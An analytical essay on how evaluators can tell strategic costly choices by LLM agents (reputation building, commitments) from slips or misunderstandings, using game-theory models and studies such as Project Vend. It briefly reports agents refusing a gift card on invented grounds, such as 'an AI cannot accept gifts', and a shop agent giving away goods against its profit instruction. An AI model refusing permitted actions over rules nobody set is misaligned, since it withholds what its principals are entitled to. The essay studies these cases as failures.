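# How to Tell a Commitment or Reputation Strategy from a Mistake in AI Agents

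## Why one costly choice cannot show whether it was a strategy or a mistake

An LLM agent is a large language model set up to take actions over many steps, not only to answer questions. Such agents can trade, negotiate and run small businesses. Sometimes an agent takes a locally costly action, meaning one with a worse result than an available alternative if only the present decision counts. Such an action may be a sound strategy according to game theory, or it may be a malfunction. Anyone who tests or relies on an agent needs to tell the two apart.

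Suppose an AI agent sells a good that costs it $10 per unit. A buyer offers $12 for one unit and the agent refuses, giving up a $2 profit. There are at least five possible explanations for the refusal.

The refusal may be a slip, a random failure to carry out the agent's policy. Language models generate text partly at random, so a seller that nearly always accepts such offers may occasionally refuse one. Or the refusal may be a misunderstanding, a systematic error in which the agent follows its policy but is wrong about the rules, the payoffs or the other party. For example, a seller that mistakenly believes its cost is $13 will refuse $12 every time.

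The agent may also have made the choice on purpose. It may have a preference that profit does not capture, such as a dislike of unfair splits, a wish for this buyer to do badly, or a norm against haggling instilled by training. It may be following a reputation strategy, accepting a loss now so that others expect certain behavior and treat it better later. If buyers learn that it rejects $12, they may open at $15. Or it may be keeping a commitment, which means following a policy fixed in advance even when breaking it would pay more at that moment. For example, it may have set a price floor of $15 before any buyer appeared.

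The same ambiguity appears in experiments on people. In the ultimatum game, one of two strangers proposes how to divide $100, and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Aumann, in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, reports that responders usually reject an 80–20 split, giving up $20. The players are anonymous and meet only once, so Aumann sets reputation aside. The rejection could still reflect a preference, such as pride or a desire for revenge, or it could follow a general rule against letting others mistreat you, which benefits people overall but loses money in this case. Aumann takes the second view and treats pride and revenge as the mechanism behind the rule.

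A real shop produced a case similar to the seller's. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic listed this as a failure, probably rightly, but the lost sale alone does not show that it was one. The agent's other choices are better evidence. It priced metal cubes below cost, gave out discount codes when customers pressed for them, and gave some goods away, which a seller building a reputation for hard bargaining would be unlikely to do. It is less clear what kind of failure the lost sale was. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. That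 would explain the discounts, but a model eager to please should have ordered the drinks.

Agents can also give different reasons for the same refusal. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a paper written for a joke conference but using real money, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agent set-ups a $5 prepaid card to spend as they liked. Seven refused. Claude's browser extension cited a safety rule against entering card details. Google's Gemini replied that an AI cannot accept gifts. Minimax 2.5 wrongly concluded that the card was stolen or fake. If the stated reasons are the real ones, some refusals came from a trained norm and at least one came from a misunderstanding of the other party. Each set-up was tested only once, so any of the refusals could also have been a slip.

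### Actions and policies

The five explanations agree about the refusal. They disagree about what the seller would do elsewhere, and game theory has exact terms for that.

An action is a single move, such as refusing an offer of $12. A history is the sequence of actions so far, such as a buyer offering $12, the seller refusing, and the buyer raising the offer to $14. A policy, which game theorists call a "strategy", is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face. *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) defines it as a function that assigns an action to every history after which it is the agent's turn, including histories that the policy itself makes impossible. Under this definition, a seller's policy of accepting any first offer above cost must also specify what the seller would do after refusing such an offer.

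A single action is consistent with many different policies. Suppose the buyer makes one offer, in whole dollars from $11 to $20. A policy specifies a yes or no for each of the ten possible offers, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If the seller refuses $12, that rules out half of them and leaves 512. The remaining policies include accepting only offers of $15 or more, refusing every offer, and the odd policy of rejecting $12 but accepting $11. The number of possible policies grows much faster once buyers return and the seller's answer can depend on earlier dealings.

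Observing more ordinary trade may not help. If buyers know that the seller turns down anything under $15, nobody offers $12. The sales record then contains only deals at $15 or more and no refusals, even though the seller's willingness to refuse is what keeps the price up. The $12 offer is off-path, meaning that it does not arise when everyone follows their policies. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading the off-path parts of a policy as the other players' beliefs about what the player would do. The value of a seller's reputation lies entirely in those beliefs.

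### The prisoner's dilemma and four policies for playing it

Much of the research on LLM agents uses a simpler game than bargaining, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In a repeated game, where the same players play many rounds, choices can depend on earlier ones, and later gains can make up for what a player loses by cooperating now if future payoffs matter enough.

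Four policies come up constantly:

- Always-cooperate cooperates in every round, whatever the partner does.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and defects forever after.
- Win-stay lose-shift starts by cooperating, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3, and switches after a 1 or a 0.

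Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift all cooperate in every round when paired with one another, so a record of that play cannot identify any of them. If the partner defects once without provocation, always-cooperate keeps cooperating and the other three defect in the next round. If the partner has returned to cooperating by then, tit-for-tat cooperates again one round later, while grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift keep defecting. Telling those two apart requires a round in which both players defect, after which only win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperating.

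In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model for its opening move 50 times. They also told it how the previous round had gone and asked for its next move, 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes. After mutual cooperation, the models cooperated again, so they would have looked the same in a game where neither player defected. But after mutual defection, GPT-4o defected every time, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated every time, and Llama 3.3 cooperated in 28 of 50 trials. GPT-4o's full set of answers matches grim trigger, and Claude's matches Forgiver, a milder policy that defects only right after the partner has exploited it.

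A mistake is harder to identify when other agents respond to it. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any constant error rate below one half lowers their long-run average to that of random play, which with these payoffs is 2.25 points a round instead of 3. An evaluator who starts reading the log in the middle sees two agents exploiting each other in turn, even though only one move may have departed from either agent's policy.

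### What each explanation predicts elsewhere

Suppose an evaluator repeats the $12 offer to the seller, changing one thing each time. In "no future rounds", the seller knows it will make no further sales. In "no observers", no later buyer can learn of its answer. In "many reruns", fresh copies of the agent face the identical situation. "Higher stakes" multiplies every dollar amount, present and future, by 100. In "different partner", the buyer has no connection to the first one. The sign (=) marks a prediction that matches at least one other explanation's prediction in the same column.

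| Explanation | No future rounds | No observers | Many reruns | Higher stakes | Different partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Accepts (=) | Accepts (=) | Accepts in most runs | Accepts (=) | Accepts (=) |
| Misunderstanding | Refuses (=) | Refuses (=) | Refuses in most runs (=) | Refuses (=) | Refuses if it has its cost wrong (=); accepts if it had the first buyer wrong (=) |
| Preference | Refuses (=) | Refuses (=) | Refuses in most runs (=) | Accepts once the lost profit outweighs the preference (=) | Refuses out of fairness or a norm (=); accepts if the motive was spite toward the first buyer (=) |
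| Reputation strategy | Accepts (=) | Accepts (=) | Refuses in most runs (=) | Refuses, since the future gains grow too (=) | Refuses if later buyers will hear of it (=); otherwise accepts (=) |
| Commitment | Refuses (=) | Refuses (=) | Refuses in most runs (=) | Refuses (=) | Refuses (=) |

Only the prediction for a slip under many reruns is unmarked in the table. Every other prediction is shared by at least one other explanation, so an evaluator has to combine several changes, and the order matters. If the evaluator removes any future dealings and the seller then accepts, the first refusal could have been a reputation strategy or a slip, so reruns should come first. The rows for misunderstanding and commitment barely differ, and separating them takes a test outside the table, such as telling the seller its true cost and repeating the offer.

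*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) ran models at least 30 times on most tasks and split their error into a part that stays the same across reruns (squared bias) and a part that varies (variance). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. For a yes-or-no decision with squared error, a seller that wrongly refuses in a share q of reruns has total error q, squared bias q² and variance q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. Wrongly refusing in 3 of 100 runs gives 0.97, which looks like slips, while refusing in 97 gives 0.03. The varying share grew as the models in the study reasoned or acted for longer, so one strange move late in a long task is some reason to suspect a slip.

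The measure has two limits here. First, it needs a target, and treating acceptance as the right answer assumes that refusing was wrong, so a deliberate price floor would count entirely as bias. Second, variation can be part of a policy. In an experiment by Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after its partner had exploited it. They classify its play as a form of generous tit-for-tat, a policy that forgives some defections at random.

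The last round of the same team's ten-round games belongs in the column without a future. The models were told that a game would last exactly ten rounds, and four of the five cooperated to the end. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round. Defecting in that round earns more points whatever the partner does, and a reputation can't help because no rounds follow. The four were therefore not following a reputation strategy there, but they may have misunderstood the game, preferred to cooperate or been keeping a commitment. In a separate test, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost constantly when a sentence told them to maximize their own points, so some of their cooperation may have come from how they understood the goal.

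Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number can, in principle, separate preferences from calculation. It changes no best response, so an agent that only maximizes points should play the same way at every scale. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied all payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10 and found that cooperation changed with the scale. This fits a preference that the agent gives up when enough points are at stake, or trouble reading the numbers, better than it fits a worked-out strategy.

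An agent's misunderstandings of its partner are the easiest errors to mistake for strategy. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), models that could not identify their opponent's policy tended to defect, even against tit-for-tat. An observer could mistake that defection for punishment. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) finds gaps between models' observations and their beliefs, and between their beliefs and their actions, so the error can start at either point.

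A choice can also be both a strategy and a mistake. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an LLM agent reported its confidence to a user, who then decided whether to delegate a task to it for a fee. The agent weighed the present fee against its reputation, as it should in theory, but it underestimated how safe that reputation was. Where future payoffs were guaranteed, it expected less than half of the fee. Its caution was a reputation strategy based on a misunderstanding.

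An LLM agent may not know its payoffs, and it may want something besides profit, so the cost of its choice is not reliable evidence of intent. Dorner (2021) argues in *Algorithmic collusion* that retaliation which hurts the retaliating firm only makes sense as part of a deliberate long-term strategy, whereas a price cut that costs the firm little may be plain competition. That inference works for a firm that knows its payoffs and wants only profit.

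Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, however. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even if an observer knows an agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise, any goal is compatible with that policy, given a suitable account of how the agent turns goals into actions. The seller might want to refuse $12 and do so rationally, want nothing and refuse by reflex, or hate refusing and reliably pick what it hates most. Choosing the simplest account does not help, the paper argues, because absurd accounts like these are among the simplest. The table avoids the problem only by assuming that the seller likes money, other things equal, and that its slips are rare and random. Those assumptions are fair for an agent instructed to make a profit, but they do not come from observing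 its behavior.

An evaluator who scores a sound strategy as a failure may train away the firmness that kept prices at $15. Excusing a failure as strategy leaves in use a seller that is wrong about its own costs and will keep turning down profitable offers.

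## When refusing or retaliating pays: repeated games and reputation

If we know how buyers will react, we can calculate whether a seller that wants only money should refuse $12. Each $12 sale earns the seller $2. Suppose buyers can see its earlier dealings and start offering $18 after it has refused k times, so it earns $8 a round from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the seller values a dollar one round later relative to a dollar now.

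Accepting every offer is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Refusing earns nothing for k rounds and $8 a round afterwards, which is worth 8δᵏ/(1 − δ). So refusing pays when δᵏ ≥ 1/4. If one refusal convinces buyers, δ has to be at least 0.25. If it takes three, δ has to be at least about 0.63, and if it takes five, about 0.76. These thresholds are higher if buyers raise their offers by less. If they go up only to $15, the later profit is $5 a round and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 2/5, so if it takes three refusals, δ has to be at least about 0.74.

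δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. On that reading, δᵏ is the probability that trade lasts long enough for the seller to see its first $18 offer, and at the threshold this probability is one in four. A seller that is only just right to refuse will therefore end up with nothing in three runs out of four. An evaluator who grades single runs by their profit would mark most of them as failures.

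The arithmetic also limits which patterns of refusal make sense. Each refusal leaves fewer still needed, so if the first was worth making, the second is worth even more. A seller that refuses twice and then takes the third $12 offer was not following this plan, unless it learned something in between, such as that buyers were slower to react than it had thought. In a round the seller knows is the last, refusing gives up $2 and can't influence later offers, so a seller that wants only money never refuses there, however patient it is.

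### Retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

The same comparison shows when the threat of retaliation can keep two players cooperating. If two players both follow grim trigger and have the usual payoffs, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and, because the partner never cooperates again, 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

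3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

In general, if T is the payoff for defecting alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the cheater's loss in each later round.

The threshold for cooperation can be sharp. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection is the only equilibrium for any δ below 1/2, but at 1/2 there are many others, including full cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the grim-trigger threshold is also 1/2. All six defected when they played only once. If such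 a model cooperates when there is a good chance of further rounds, the prospect of those rounds is a plausible reason. If it cooperates with a grim-trigger partner when the chance of another round is only 0.4, it earns less than it would by defecting, so the cooperation needs another explanation.

### Which threats are credible

A threat can keep a price high without the seller ever having to act on it, so an empty threat is easy to mistake for a strategy. Suppose there is only one round, and the seller announces that it will refuse anything under $18. If the buyer believes this and offers $18, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better given the other's policy. But if the buyer offers $12 instead, the seller earns $2 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a buyer who knows what the seller wants should not believe the threat.

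Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out threats of this kind. It requires that the policies be best responses to each other from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never reach. In the repeated version of the seller's problem, refusing can meet this requirement. Suppose that buyers offer $18 but would go back to $12 for good if the seller ever accepted $12. If a buyer then offers $12, the seller loses one round of profit by refusing but keeps the later $18 offers, so the threat to refuse is credible for any δ of at least 1/4.

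Grim trigger passes too, because once both players are set to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating alone. Tit-for-tat generally fails. When one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, retaliation sets off alternating defections. With δ at 0.9, the retaliator's payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on are worth about 26.3. If it ignores the defection, both return to earning 3 a round, worth 30. Retaliating therefore earns less overall, even though tit-for-tat prescribes it and it wins 5 points in the next round.

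A seller needs a further reason to go through with a price war that loses it money. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, describes a set of policies as an intended path of play plus a punishment path for each deviation, where deviations include failing to carry out an earlier punishment. A seller that skips its part in a price war therefore triggers a new one against itself. Abreu also showed, as Fudenberg and Maskin recount, that the punishment need not depend on which deviation the player made. Any outcome that some equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained by a simple rule under which every deviation by a given player triggers the worst equilibrium for that player.

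An agent's log can be hard to interpret because a harsh response to a trivial offense, or even an attack on someone who has harmed nobody, may be part of a consistent policy. Tewolde and colleagues discuss "second-order free riders", players who never cheat but leave the burden of punishing cheats to others. An agent that always cooperates is one, and a policy that enforces punishment may have to penalize it. The penalty would look like unprovoked aggression to an evaluator who knows only the two agents' dealings with each other.

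### Punishing when nobody cheated

Punishment can be correct even when no one has done anything wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agreed to restrict output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price may mean that a member cheated by producing more or that demand was weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms start a price war of fixed length, then return to the agreement.

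In equilibrium nobody cheats, because the risk of setting off a price war outweighs the gain. Every price war therefore follows weak demand, and every firm could work this out. The firms still have to fight, because if they ignored low prices whenever they were confident that nobody had cheated, cheating would go unpunished and their confidence would no longer be justified.

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, gives a formula for the loss from such false alarms in a simpler setting. A restaurant earns 2 points a round if it works hard and customers order the expensive dish, and 3 if it slacks and they still order it. Customers see only whether the meal was good. Suppose hard work produces a good meal 90% of the time and slacking 40% of the time. Slacking then raises the chance of a bad meal by 50 percentage points, so a bad meal has to reduce the restaurant's future earnings by 2 points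 to cancel the 1-point gain from slacking. A hard-working restaurant still serves a bad meal 10% of the time, so it loses 0.2 points a round on average and can sustain at most 1.8.

An evaluator who finds that an agent retaliated against an innocent partner should ask what the agent could see at the time. In the Green–Porter model, a price war starts after a bad signal and ends after a set period. Hostility that starts without such a signal, or whose length follows no rule, doesn't fit the model.

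### The chain-store paradox

The calculations for the seller assumed that buyers only react to refusals. Buyers who think about the seller's incentives are less likely to be swayed by a refusal, especially when they know that trade will end. Selten turned this into a famous puzzle about a chain store that operates in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or fight a price war.

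Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, give this game simple payoffs. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, b (between 0 and 1) if it opens and shares the market, and b − 1 if it has to fight. The chain gets a (more than 1) if the rival stays out, 0 if they share, and −1 if they fight. Let b = 1/2 and a = 2. The chain loses 1 by fighting a rival instead of sharing and gains 2 by keeping another away, so it seems that the chain should fight early to scare off the rest.

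In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival opens. In the second-to-last town, a fight would cost 1 and could not change what happens in the last, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens and the chain never fights. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called this a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behavior, and suggested that explaining what people do would take a theory of limited rationality.

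Kreps and Wilson's solution is to make rivals slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. Suppose rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is tough, meaning it likes to fight and always will, and a 90% chance that it is ordinary, with the payoffs above.

In the last town, an ordinary chain shares the market and a tough one fights. The rival expects 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 from opening, so it opens. It would stay out only if it put the chance of a tough chain above 1/2.

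In the second-to-last town, if an ordinary chain shares the market, it gives itself away, the last rival opens, and the chain earns 0 in total. Could it always fight instead? Then a fight would tell the last rival nothing. The chance of toughness would stay at 10%, the rival would open anyway, and the chain would have paid 1 for no benefit. Could it never fight? Then a fight would prove toughness and scare off the last rival, so an ordinary chain would gain 2 for a cost of 1 by fighting after all. The only stable answer is to fight some of the time, just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's estimate to exactly 1/2. If f is the probability that an ordinary chain fights, Bayes' rule gives

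0.1/(0.1 + 0.9f) = 1/2, so f = 1/9.

The last rival is then indifferent between opening and staying out, and it stays out half the time. The ordinary chain is indifferent between fighting and not fighting, because a fight costs it 1 and gives it a 50% chance of earning 2. The overall chance of a fight in the second-to-last town is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20%. A rival there opens because it expects to gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

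The same reasoning gives the earlier towns. Each row below assumes that no rival has opened yet, so that the estimate is still 10%.

| Towns left | Chance that an ordinary chain would fight | Overall chance of a fight | Rival's expected profit from opening | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.4 | Opens |
| 2 | 1/9 | 20% | 0.3 | Opens |
| 3 | 1/3 | 40% | 0.1 | Opens |
| 4 | 7/9 | 80% | −0.3 | Stays out |
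| 5 or more | 1 | 100% | −0.5 | Stays out |

With five or more towns left, an ordinary chain would certainly fight a rival that entered. Rivals know this and stay out, so the chain never has to fight. Kreps and Wilson find that, with b = 1/2, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough keeps rivals away as long as more than ten towns remain.

The ordinary chain maintains its reputation by imitating a committed one. The two would respond in the same way while many towns remain, so an evaluator can tell them apart only in the last few towns. Near the end, the correct policy is random. With two towns left, an ordinary chain faced with a rival fights in about one rerun out of nine, which an evaluator could easily mistake for an occasional slip.

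*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result by a slightly different route. Rivals suspect that the incumbent may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting, because it has bound itself in advance, is playing a larger game that they can't see, or isn't fully rational. Such suspicions are natural with LLM agents, since outsiders rarely know what norms a model has learned in training. In one of the paper's examples, a rival that enters gives up a payoff worth at least three quarters of the most it could gain by entering. An incumbent that always fights then faces at most 4 challengers if the initial suspicion is about one in a thousand, and at most 14 if it is about one in a billion, no matter how many markets there are.

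Milgrom and Roberts also show that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often or with less delay. A firm that will face fifty more rivals should accept larger losses to protect its reputation than one that will face three. The theory fits an agent poorly if its willingness to take losses is unrelated to how much business lies ahead.

When two sides each have a reputation to protect, both can lose money and still be playing well. Kreps and Wilson analyze a version in which the chain faces a single rival repeatedly and each side is unsure how tough the other is. The result resembles a game of chicken, since each side loses money in every round it continues but hopes the other will give in first. Two agents stuck in a ruinous price war are therefore not necessarily malfunctioning.

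The prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds has the same structure. Backward induction leads rational players to defect in every round. But Mailath explains that if each player thinks the other might be mechanically playing tit-for-tat, rational players cooperate in the early rounds of a long enough game. So a language model's early cooperation might be strategic even if its cooperation in the last round is not.

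### How much a reputation guarantees

These results concern particular games. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result for a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all earlier play. Consider the action the long-lived player would choose if it could publicly commit to one. Suppose the opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to its really being committed to that action. Then its average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least some amount that, as δ approaches 1, approaches the payoff it would get from public commitment.

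Mailath illustrates why with a firm like the restaurant, except that customers can now see its effort. If customers have no doubt about the firm's type and δ is at least 1/2, the firm can average anything from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. Now suppose customers think the firm might be a type that always works hard, which an ordinary firm can imitate. In an equilibrium without randomizing, the imitator at worst earns nothing in one round, because customers expect it to slack and order the cheap dish. After seeing it work hard, they conclude that it is the hard-working type and order the expensive dish from then on. Imitation therefore guarantees an average of at least 2δ, or 1.9 when δ is 0.95.

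The guarantee is weaker when players move in turn, because opponents may never see the relevant behavior. For example, a shop can't become known for treating customers well if nobody comes in.

The theorem also doesn't settle how the long-lived player will behave. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, calculate how rarely a patient player can take the valuable action in equilibrium and still get the guaranteed payoff. With the payoffs in Mailath's example, their formula gives one third, so a firm with a valuable reputation for hard work may work hard only a third of the time. When customers see effort only through noisy signals, they eventually learn the firm's true type, and the reputation fades. A reputation strategy can therefore produce an inconsistent record, or a lapse after a long consistent stretch.

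### Why "it could be strategic" is a weak claim

Almost any behavior seems to have a strategic explanation, and for patient agents the folk theorem comes close to proving it. The theorem covers games that repeat without a known end. In the strong version that Fudenberg and Maskin prove, any feasible average payoffs can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium of a two-player game if both players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. With three or more players, the theorem needs one further technical condition. Benoît and Krishna (1996) summarize such results by calling the set of equilibrium outcomes "essentially unrestricted".

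For example, suppose two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma both cooperate for two rounds, then one defects in the third while the other keeps cooperating, and the pattern repeats. The second agent accepts exploitation every third round and never retaliates, which looks like a bug or extreme submissiveness. But it averages 2 points a round, more than the 1 it would get if both defected. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection, neither agent can gain by departing when δ is at least 0.75.

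Milgrom and Roberts show that if the number of towns is infinite, the chain store game has uncountably many equilibria, even when rivals have no doubt about the chain's type. In one family of equilibria, rivals always open in, say, every hundredth town and the chain always lets them, but it fights any rival that opens elsewhere. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that the equilibrium concept "lacks any effective predictive power" in this setting, which is one reason they prefer a finite game with a little doubt about the chain's type.

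Making the game finite narrows the predictions less than it first appears. Kreps and Wilson's model gives sharp predictions because it assumes one particular kind of unusual chain store, one that always fights. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a theorist can support any outcome the infinite game allows by choosing a different kind of irrational player, still with a tiny probability.

*The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2018) studies patient players who occasionally make mistakes, in populations where policies that earn more become more common. Win-stay lose-shift is robust in this setting, but grim trigger and constant defection are not, because forgiving policies lose less after a mistake. This is some reason to doubt that an unforgiving policy would survive long competition. The result is a weaker guide to a single model that learned its habits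 from text and from training on other tasks. Experiments with people have also found little use of win-stay lose-shift.

An evaluator learns very little from the claim that a costly act "could be strategic" unless its defender names a complete policy. For example, the seller might refuse every offer under $15 while later buyers are watching, because it expects buyers to move up to $15 after three refusals. That policy requires a δ of at least about 0.74. If the seller knows that trade has only an even chance of continuing after each round, δ is at most 0.5 and the defense fails. The defender could instead claim that one refusal is enough, which requires a δ of only 0.4. But then buyers should raise their offers after the first refusal. If they don't and the seller keeps refusing, this defense fails too.

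The policy also has to predict what the seller will do in situations that nobody has observed yet. The $15 policy implies that the seller will refuse $14 from a new buyer and accept $15, but will take $12 in a last round or when no later buyer can find out. An evaluator can write these predictions down and then create the situations, much as economists force a pricing algorithm to cut its price and watch how its rivals respond. The predictions have to come first because, as the folk theorem shows, repeated games can have so many equilibria that someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find one that fits.

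A defense based on reputation also depends on what the audience could believe. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium partly by whether the kind of irrationality behind it is believable. Here, buyers would have to seriously suspect that the seller can't accept $12. If they can see that its only instruction is to maximize profit, they may have little doubt that it can, and refusing may do little to build a reputation.

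## Commitments kept when no future reward depends on them

A seller who wants only money should take $12 in a last round if its policy had no effect on the offer. But if the buyer chose $12 because it expected the seller to accept, a seller known to refuse might have received a better offer. So an agent can refuse or retaliate in a final, unobserved round and still be following the policy that earns it the most.

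### Binding oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and won't believe a claim that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would refuse, and a seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

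An observer who didn't know about the bet would see the buyer turn down a $3,000 gain. An evaluator should therefore check whether something outside the log has changed an agent's payoffs before asking about its motives. Instructions can have the same effect as the bet. Schelling mentions a purchasing agent authorized to pay at most $16,000. An LLM agent whose owner has set a price limit is in a similar position.

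The tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment. It can also backfire. If a buyer and seller bargain by letter and each signs a binding offer before receiving the other's, they may commit to incompatible prices and lose a deal both wanted.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Often no third party is available to take the bet. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines being stranded in a desert at night. A stranger could drive him home for a reward, which Parfit can pay only on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, and he knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him. The stranger sees this too and has no reason to help.

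*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assigns numbers to Parfit's Hitchhiker. The ride costs $1,000, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, including the 1% chance that the driver misjudges them, while someone who wouldn't pay loses $990,000. Paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy is even slightly above 50%, so the argument still holds if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

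### A buyer that can read the seller's code

The seller's case works the same way. Suppose a buyer will make one offer, either $12 or $18, and never return, and would rather pay $18 than go without. Before making the offer, the buyer reads the seller's code and predicts whether the seller would refuse $12. It offers $18 if it predicts a refusal and $12 otherwise. This is plausible for LLM agents, because anyone with the same model and prompt can run the agent many times and see what it does.

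The seller's policy now affects the offer. If the seller's cost is $10, a firm seller that refuses $12 earns $8 when the buyer predicts its policy correctly and nothing otherwise. An easy seller that accepts $12 earns $2 when the buyer predicts correctly and $8 when the buyer mistakes it for a firm one. If the buyer is right with probability p, the firm seller averages 8p and the easy seller averages 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p. The firm seller therefore earns more on average when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

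| Buyer's accuracy | Firm seller's average profit | Easy seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 75% | $6.00 | $3.50 |
| 90% | $7.20 | $2.60 |
| 100% | $8.00 | $2.00 |

At 50% accuracy, the buyer's prediction is no better than a coin toss, so firmness only loses sales. At 100%, the firm seller never has to refuse an offer. In between, the buyer sometimes offers $12 by mistake, and the seller refuses even though refusing gains it nothing at that point. With a 90% accurate buyer, this happens in one run out of ten, and an evaluator who looked only at those runs would see the seller give up $2 for no apparent reason.

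### Theories that choose policies

Several philosophers have argued that a rational agent should carry out the part of such a policy that leaves it worse off, even when nothing forces it to. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that benefits it most. A constrained maximizer cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would benefit it more, and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their disposition better than chance but not perfectly.

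Whether constraint is the better strategy depends on how accurate those guesses are. Let p now be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one, and r the share of constrained maximizers in the population. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q and a straightforward one averages 1 + 4rq. The constrained maximizer does better when p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/2r. Recognition therefore has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as being fooled if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is.

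Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) examines how a single agent carries out plans over time. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what it will prefer later and rejects any plan it would abandon. A sophisticated seller foresees that it would take the $12, so it never adopts the firm policy unless it can find something like Schelling's bet. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and then follows it, even though nothing external forces it to continue.

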